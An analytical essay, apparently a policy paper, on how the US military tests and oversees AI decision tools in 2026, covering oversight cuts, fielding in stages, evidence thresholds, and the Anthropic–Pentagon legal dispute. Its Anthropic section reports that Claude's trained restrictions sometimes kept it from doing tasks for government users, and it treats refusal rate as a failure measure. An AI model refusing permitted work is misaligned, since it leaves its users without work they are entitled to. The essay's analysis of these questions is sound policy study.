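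Hegseth justified the decision by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that this work slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

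The cut reduced the independent check on operational tests but did not end the tests themselves, because the services' own test agencies carry out most of the testing. With more than 200 programmes on the oversight list, the average rose from a little over two programmes per person to more than four. Some of the work may have been redundant, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the review. The timing was poor for AI, because the office had issued its demanding new manual less than six months earlier.

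The law entitles the director to "sufficient" staff but doesn't set a number. The defense secretary, whose programmes the office reports on, therefore has a lot of room to decide how many people the office needs.

### Permission to skip the rules

In January 2026, Hegseth issued a new AI strategy under the department's other name, the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers" in areas including "test and evaluation and certification", and that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

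The strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot cancel the operational test that the law requires for a major weapon. But Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 are department policy, so on a plain reading the board can waive much of what they add to the law. It is less clear what would happen if the board waived a step for a system on the oversight list and DOT&E's director refused to approve the change.

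The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and approves the developmental test strategies of the largest programmes under oversight. Since August 2025, the department's chief AI office has also reported to the under secretary. In 1983, Congress tried to end a similar overlap in operational testing.

The strategy also orders the AI office to arrange for new models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release. Companies' ability to meet that deadline is to be "a primary procurement criterion". The department will track AI's deployment speed, use and effect on missions. The strategy doesn't set a maximum error rate or name a test that a new model must pass before deployment.

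A project called Mystic Depot is meant to evaluate AI models as they come out. If it works, the 30-day target would leave room for at least some testing. But an evaluation only protects people if a bad result can delay a model's release to the troops, and the strategy does not give anyone that specific power.

In April 2026, the Pentagon also revised its doctrine for choosing targets. Bloomberg obtained the unpublished document. According to its story, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the ladder of roles, that would be a step from recommending to acting unless a person objects. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on such systems but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always involved in critical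 decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

### The president's memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, replaced a memorandum from Joe Biden's presidency and extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from "cautious governance first" to speed first. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), lists its four themes as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance leaves room for testing, but the memorandum also tells agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy. A supplier that wants limits on how the military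 uses its model may therefore lose its contract.

The most important order for testing was to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No revised directive appears to have become public by late November, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, objecting that a hasty revision could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or local civilians. He argued that the United States could lose the use of a foreign base after one such accident, so an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing one. He asked how the department would prevent this, including for targets that decision-support software recommends, which the current directive does not cover.

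His worry about the deadline is reasonable, but an update would not necessarily weaken the directive. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon and that the definitions need updating. A revision could also bring targeting software under the testing rules, though the memorandum's emphasis on removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" makes that less likely.

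### When refusing is harder than approving

An official who has the power to refuse may still find it easier to approve. A memo on defences against drones, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, gives officials several reasons to say yes. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out its terms:

- An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.
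- If an official has not answered within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify the defense secretary's office.
- Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need.
- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a change has created a new risk.

ExecutiveGov does not mention any requirement for officials to sign an explanation when they approve a system. Officials will face immediate complaints if they block a good system but may never have to account for approving a bad one. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

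There are good arguments for parts of this, since drones kill people while officials deliberate and repeating an identical safety review wastes time. Temporary approvals under the memo also require tests indicating that the risk is low or manageable. The ban on repeat reviews is riskier for AI, because a program can fail after a change in weather or terrain that nobody considered "material".

Two days later, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The project would rely more on evidence from the field. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems the military buys in large numbers. "Evidence will decide outcomes," they promised, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They did not say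 when operational testing would begin.

Combat is realistic, but it is a poor test if nobody records the failures, and those failures harm the people under fire. Someone other than a system's sponsors should also judge its results. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create a similar command with its own budget and authority to run operational tests. This would not be a new arrangement, since the services' own agencies already test what the services buy, but DOT&E would have another tester to oversee with half its former staff.

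### What Congress can still require

The Barrier Removal Board can't waive a statute, so Congress can protect a test by writing it into law. So far, Congress has mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act requires regular reports on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers a later provision on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive and on legal reviews.

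These provisions make it harder to waive a review quietly. Congress still cannot stop the waiver, but members who object can refuse to fund the weapon. The provisions apply only to weapons, so the department could give a chatbot a larger role in targeting without triggering any of them.

The 2026 act goes further by telling the department to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses, whether or not they are part of a weapon. It also requires a steering committee of senior officials to consider more advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that these officials are already busy and may hand the work to subordinates with less power, who could satisfy Congress with a report and postpone the harder disagreements. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the committee within 60 days.

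If the Army's chatbot did badly in a test, the defense secretary or deputy secretary could stop its use, and a commander could decline to use it. DOT&E's director could report the failure to Congress if the chatbot was on the oversight list. No official outside the chain of command could simply order the Army to stop using it.

### Ten projects out of 378

*Artificial Intelligence*, published by Congress's auditors at GAO on 14 October 2026, examines how closely the department follows its own guidance on "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach is based on ethical principles from 2020 and six tenets from a 2021 memo, which include testing systems and monitoring them in use. In 2022, the department divided the work of applying the principles and tenets into 64 tasks. Unlike Directive 3000.09, this guidance covers all kinds of AI, including chatbots.

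The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, whose tasks included recognising targets and supporting tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports some of the officials' answers.

| Answer | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in using the project in the field | 6 |
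| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment | 3 |

The first answer is not necessarily bad news, because a team that looks for risks should find some. The other two are more worrying. Without monitoring, nobody will notice when the pictures reaching a target detector no longer resemble those in its tests. But most of the ten teams had at least started to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

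Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 17 to 69 percent. But GAO chose them from selected parts of the department, so the true share could be outside that range.

The Responsible AI Division, which helps project teams follow the guidance, had authority from 2023 to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and GAO reported that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. If the three staff divided the 378 uses among themselves and spent a week on each, they would need almost two and a half years. The division also has two jobs that can conflict. Officials told GAO that it was supposed to build trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, and also to streamline the rules that slow adoption.

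GAO recommended that the AI office deal with the staff shortage and define the roles and meeting schedule of the forum where officials discuss Responsible AI problems. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the department had signalled that its staff should follow the six tenets, but that the tenets were only in a memo and "not a department instruction".

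## What evidence each decision role should require

The Pentagon's manual for testing AI sets no maximum error rate, so someone still has to decide how much evidence a system needs before it has a role in a decision. Some people think an army should wait until tests show that a system works, while others think it should start using one as soon as it seems better than the current method.

### Two arguments

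The argument for proof first runs:

1. Some of the system's errors would kill people, and nobody could undo them.
2. The people who review its output do not reliably catch its errors.
3. Nobody should take such a risk without knowing how large it is.
4. Only tests that resemble real use can show how large it is.
5. So the system should pass such tests before an army uses it.

The argument for fielding early runs:

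1. Delay costs lives too, if the system would have saved some.
2. Some faults appear only in use, so longer testing would not find them.
3. The people who do the job now also make errors.
4. An army should use whichever method is likely to do less harm.
5. So it should use the system as soon as it seems better than the present method.

Most of these premises are compatible. The conflict is over whether an army should avoid a risk that nobody has measured, even when the alternative seems worse.

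Armies have rarely measured how often their own analysts are wrong, so an army that keeps its analysts and rejects AI software is also taking a risk of unknown size. This is the weakest point in the argument for requiring proof before AI is used.

Before a proper test, the impression that a system is better comes mainly from its makers, its promoters and a few demonstrations, which weakens the argument for fielding it early. The Air Force's experimental targeting program seemed excellent until its developers tried it with a different sensor. Some faults do appear only in use, but that supports early use only where somebody would notice the faults.

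### Where the two sides really disagree

Which argument is stronger depends on whether errors can be put right, how soon anyone notices them, and who suffers from them. The first two can go into a rough formula:

lasting harm = errors per day × days until someone notices × share of errors that nobody can put right

Suppose two programs each make one mistake a day, and their users fix the fault as soon as they notice it. The first program orders spare parts. A depot notices the wrong parts after two days, and one mistake in 20 does lasting harm, for example when a vehicle breaks down under fire. The second program picks buildings to bomb. Investigators take 200 days to find out that it has been choosing the wrong ones, and nobody can undo any of those mistakes.

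| | Spare parts | Buildings to bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days until someone notices | 2 | 200 |
| Share that nobody can put right | 5% | 100% |
| Errors that do lasting harm | 0.1 | 200 |

The error rates are the same, but the second program does 2,000 times as much lasting harm. The army could reduce that harm by 95 percent by investigating strikes within ten days, which would help as much as making the program 20 times more accurate. Even then, ten wrong buildings would be too many to hit before finding a fault.

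Some people harmed by an error can also report it more easily than others. A soldier with a faulty radio can complain to an officer the same day. A family living beside a building wrongly chosen as a target may have no one to tell, and the army may not believe them. The army therefore tends to take longer to notice errors that harm outsiders. It also has a duty to protect its soldier, who may prefer an unproven device to none, while the family never agreed to the risk.

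A supporter of early fielding could rightly argue that civilians would benefit if the software chose targets more accurately than people do, so delay can kill civilians as well as soldiers. This is a reason to measure the accuracy of both methods quickly, because civilians gain nothing from software that only seems more accurate.

A mass missile attack is a harder case, because shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting a missile hit a city are both irreversible. An army may have to rely on an automatic mode that it could test only in simulations and on a few real targets. It can limit the risk by using that mode only during such an attack, which the Patriot crews in 2003 did not do.

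### What researchers have proposed

The 2025 report by CNAS focuses on making systems easier to test. It recommends selecting AI systems for extra scrutiny based on the features that make them hard to test, because a broad definition of AI would also include old software that testers understand well. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so testers do not miss "hidden AI". Officials should also turn principles such as "equitability" into measurements, and give testers and contractors the same simulation tools.

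*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, proposes testing models before the department awards a contract. Companies would have to run their models on military benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with agreed scoring methods. Department staff would then attack the models, try them in simulations of particular regions, and measure how well people and software work together. The proposal would add $10 million to an existing $10 million for testing and research.

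Its example of why people and software need testing together is a DARPA air combat programme. Expert pilots could override the software, but often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this.

The memo also calls for repeated tests after deployment, though it notes that experts have not agreed on how often to run them. The department would have to keep some benchmark tasks secret and replace them regularly so that companies could not train their models on them.

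*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), stresses a clearly defined scope for each decision-support system and training for its users. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It wants limits on what other autonomous weapons may attack, where and for how long. For software that only advises on targets, it wants people to keep making the judgements that the law of war requires.

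These proposals mostly concern how to test a system or where to limit it. They give less guidance on how much evidence a fuel forecast needs compared with a target recommendation. It is also unclear who would do the work. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the president's June 2026 memorandum assigned no office and no money to making sure AI systems are reliable. They add that hurried testing can defeat its own purpose, because soldiers stop using systems they have learned not to trust.

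### Fielding in stages

An army can get some of the benefits of early use without accepting all of the risk. Drug companies test a new medicine on a few people before they test it on thousands, and an army could widen a program's use in a similar way. For a program that proposes targets, the stages might be:

1. The program runs on live data, but nobody acts on its output. Testers compare it with what the staff chose and with what they later learn about each target.
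2. Staff use it only to look for mistakes in targets that people have already chosen.
3. It proposes targets in one area, and staff check them as thoroughly as before.
4. It proposes targets in more areas.

The first stage is safe, but it cannot show how staff will react to the program's advice. It also cannot show how an enemy would adapt, because an enemy has no reason to adapt to a program that nobody is acting on. Testers would need exercises to study both.

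Before the program starts, the army should write down the conditions for moving between stages. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 2 percent in the third stage. Each week, checkers use separate evidence to examine 100 randomly chosen recommendations, and the program goes back a stage if they find six or more errors.

| True error rate | Chance of going back in a given week |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% |
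| 5% | 38% |
| 10% | 94% |

A program that stays at 2 percent would go back by mistake about once every 65 weeks. One that worsened to 10 percent would almost certainly go back within two weeks, and one that worsened to 5 percent would probably go back within three.

Fixed conditions help because people become reluctant to give up a system they have bought and praised. Early success with the Predator, for instance, made it easier to buy the drone before it had passed its tests. Someone who does not answer to the program's promoters should do the counting. A replacement model should start at the first stage, where testers can rerun many old cases in a day.

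Staged fielding works only if checkers can find the errors before the program moves to the next stage. If it takes a year to learn the truth about a target, a month without known errors is weak evidence.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who judges reliability

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court after a dispute that was partly about who decides whether AI is reliable enough for a task. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two prohibitions.

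The company's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He acknowledged that such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence. He said the company had offered to work with the department to improve their reliability, but the department had not accepted. His objection to mass surveillance was mainly about privacy and gaps in the law, so better test results would not have settled it.

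The department argued that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to use what they buy, but it did not argue that Claude was accurate enough to run a weapon. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other companies had never raised them and would never hold a veto. The lack of objections from other companies does not show that their models are more reliable.

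The department has a good practical reason for its position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a policy group that supports the department in the case, says a vital supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

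Anthropic therefore feared that Claude would make a fatal mistake, while the department feared that it would refuse to do its job. Testers can measure both failures, as an error rate and a refusal rate. Software could do well on one measure and still fail a commander, either by often refusing lawful orders or by choosing targets inaccurately.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk". The department made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports the first two rulings in the table.

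| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | For Anthropic, at an early stage |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the designation during the case |
| 27 August | District court, California | One designation was unlawful and the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 |

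The final rulings differ partly because the cases involve different laws. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product.

The majority in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for the department's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. It noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had sometimes stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that its motives did not matter under this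 law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The California court considered the evidence of danger much weaker. The known refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

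On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had still not decided when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. For now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems.

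The courts ruled on procurement law and constitutional rights, not on whether Claude could safely control a weapon. The department could investigate that question itself. The California court found that the department and outside cloud companies already test each new Claude model before operational use, without Anthropic's supervision. But the public dispute has focused more on contracts and motives than on error rates.

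Neither Anthropic nor the department is a good final judge. Anthropic knows a lot about how its models fail, but it cannot see how the department uses them. As a supplier, it might also be too cautious because it wants to protect its reputation, or too optimistic because it wants to win a sale. The department knows the missions, but its strategy rewards fast adoption. A use can also be lawful even if a particular model cannot do it well.

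It would be better to respond to a supplier's warning with an independent test. The company would hand over its evidence of failures, the department would describe the mission, and a tester who answered to neither would measure the error and refusal rates. If the company still objected, it could decline to sell its model for that use, and the department could buy another model that passed.

That arrangement would depend on companies being willing to report weaknesses. In October, 17 former national security officials warned the appeals court that its ruling could discourage developers from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Fear of losing business could also make companies slower to admit what their models do badly.

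### Matching the evidence to the role

The table sets out the evidence software needs based on how much it contributes to a decision, as shown by the ladder of roles, and how much harm its errors can do. The numbers of trials are illustrative and follow from the earlier formulas. The last column gives the source of each row.

| Role and stakes | Trials | Realism | Tester | Monitoring | Who can withdraw it | Source |
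|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting supplies, where errors soon show | Several weeks beside the present method | Live data and past emergencies | The unit using it | Compare every forecast with the outcome | The unit's commander | Inference |
| Flagging items, where people do not see the rest | About 300 known targets in each main condition | Night, bad weather, camouflage | The service's test agency | Check a sample of unflagged items | The commander or the test agency | Inference |
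| Recommending targets | About 900 cases per method, to show 2% errors against 4% | Usual staff, wartime speed, planted errors | An office outside the programme | Check a random sample with separate evidence | The independent tester | Team tests and monitoring: Federation of American Scientists; the rest: inference |
| Attacking without approval | 3,000 without a failure, for under 1 in 1,000 | An enemy who adapts | An office outside the programme | Investigate every attack | The operator at once, the independent tester for longer | Limits on target, place and time: Red Cross; the rest: inference |
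| Advising on nuclear use | No practical number is enough | No adequate test exists | None could settle it | Too late to help | Keep it out of the role | Inference |

The biggest change from current American practice would be letting the tester withdraw a system. DOT&E can report a bad result but cannot order a commander to stop using the software. Critics would say that an official far from the fighting should not be able to take away a tool soldiers rely on, so the tester's power could be limited to suspending a system for, say, 30 days. After that, the defense secretary could restore it only by signing a public explanation, with secret details removed. Political leaders would still have the final say, but approving a system with known faults would no longer be easier than refusing it.

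### A fuel forecast

Suppose a program forecasts how much fuel a brigade will need each day, and in quiet weeks it forecasts more accurately than the human planners. Both arguments support letting the army start using the program after a few weeks. Planners see within a day whether a forecast was right, they can usually send more fuel, and the brigade itself suffers the consequences of mistakes.

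But the same role can carry different stakes. Suppose the brigade normally burns 100,000 litres a day, then goes on the attack and burns 300,000. The program was trained on data from quiet weeks and orders only 110,000, leaving the brigade 190,000 litres short each day. A reserve of 400,000 litres would cover that shortfall for about two days, and a reserve of 100,000 would cover it for about 13 hours.

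If an emergency delivery takes a day, only the first brigade can recover from the mistake. The weaker standard of evidence is therefore enough only while the reserve lasts longer than it takes to notice and fix an error. Testers should also run the program on records from past offensives, because months of good forecasts in peacetime would not reveal this problem.

### A recommended target

A program that recommends buildings to bomb needs much stronger evidence. If it cut the rate at which staff choose the wrong building from 4 percent to 2 percent, and the number of strikes stayed the same, each month of delay would lead to more deaths from mistaken strikes. But nobody knows these rates before a test, and the program could just as easily raise the error rate.

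Testers would need about 900 cases for each method to have a good chance of detecting that advantage. If they can judge ten cases a day with each method, the test takes 90 days. The delay is a drawback, as supporters of early fielding say, but three months is short compared with the years an army may use the system.

The army could also use the program during those months to look for mistakes, as in the second stage of fielding. Suppose people have listed 1,000 buildings to bomb, ten of them by mistake. The program flags 60 as doubtful, including six of those ten. If each flagged building takes an hour to check, staff can take the six off the list in 60 hours of work.

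Raising objections requires less evidence than proposing targets, because a false alarm wastes only an hour of work. The four wrong buildings the program missed are at no greater risk than before, unless staff check the rest of the list less carefully because the program found nothing wrong there. Testers could test for this by planting wrong buildings among those the program has not flagged.

### Advice on nuclear use

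Nuclear decisions have none of the features that make early use of an unproven system defensible. Nobody can recall a launched missile, an army cannot learn from a mistake in time to improve the system, and most of the victims would have had no say in the decision.

Supporters of using AI can point out that a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning, and that people also make mistakes when handling warnings. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles.

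Software could make such checks faster, but showing that it is reliable enough to trust is very hard. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a nuclear attack on any given day. A warning program detects every attack and raises a false alarm only once in 1,000 days. Then:

chance that an alarm is real ≈ 0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

For an alarm to have an even chance of being real, the program could raise only one false alarm in 100,000 days. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without a false alarm to support that claim. They could simulate those days much faster, but a simulation of missiles and radars would probably have left out the mistake with the training data.

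Advice on whether to launch is even harder to test, because nobody has correct answers to compare it with. A real decision would also have a deadline, and deadlines seemed to make one model in Payne's wargames far more aggressive. No test available now could justify giving a language model this role, even if a person made the final decision.

It may be defensible to give a program the narrower role of checking only for signs that an alarm is false, such as a missile that appears on one sensor but not on another. The program might wrongly reassure officers during a real attack, which would be a grave error. But a country with missiles on submarines could still respond later, while it could not take back a launch made in response to a false alarm. Officers would also need to receive the original sensor readings separately, as they did in 1979, so that a fault in the program could not hide them.

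Under the 2024 US-China agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, an aide could still ask a chatbot to summarise a crisis and draft the president's options. The president would still make the decision, but the chatbot would have influenced which facts and choices he saw. A rule against AI advising on nuclear use would therefore have to cover the briefing papers as well as the launch order.
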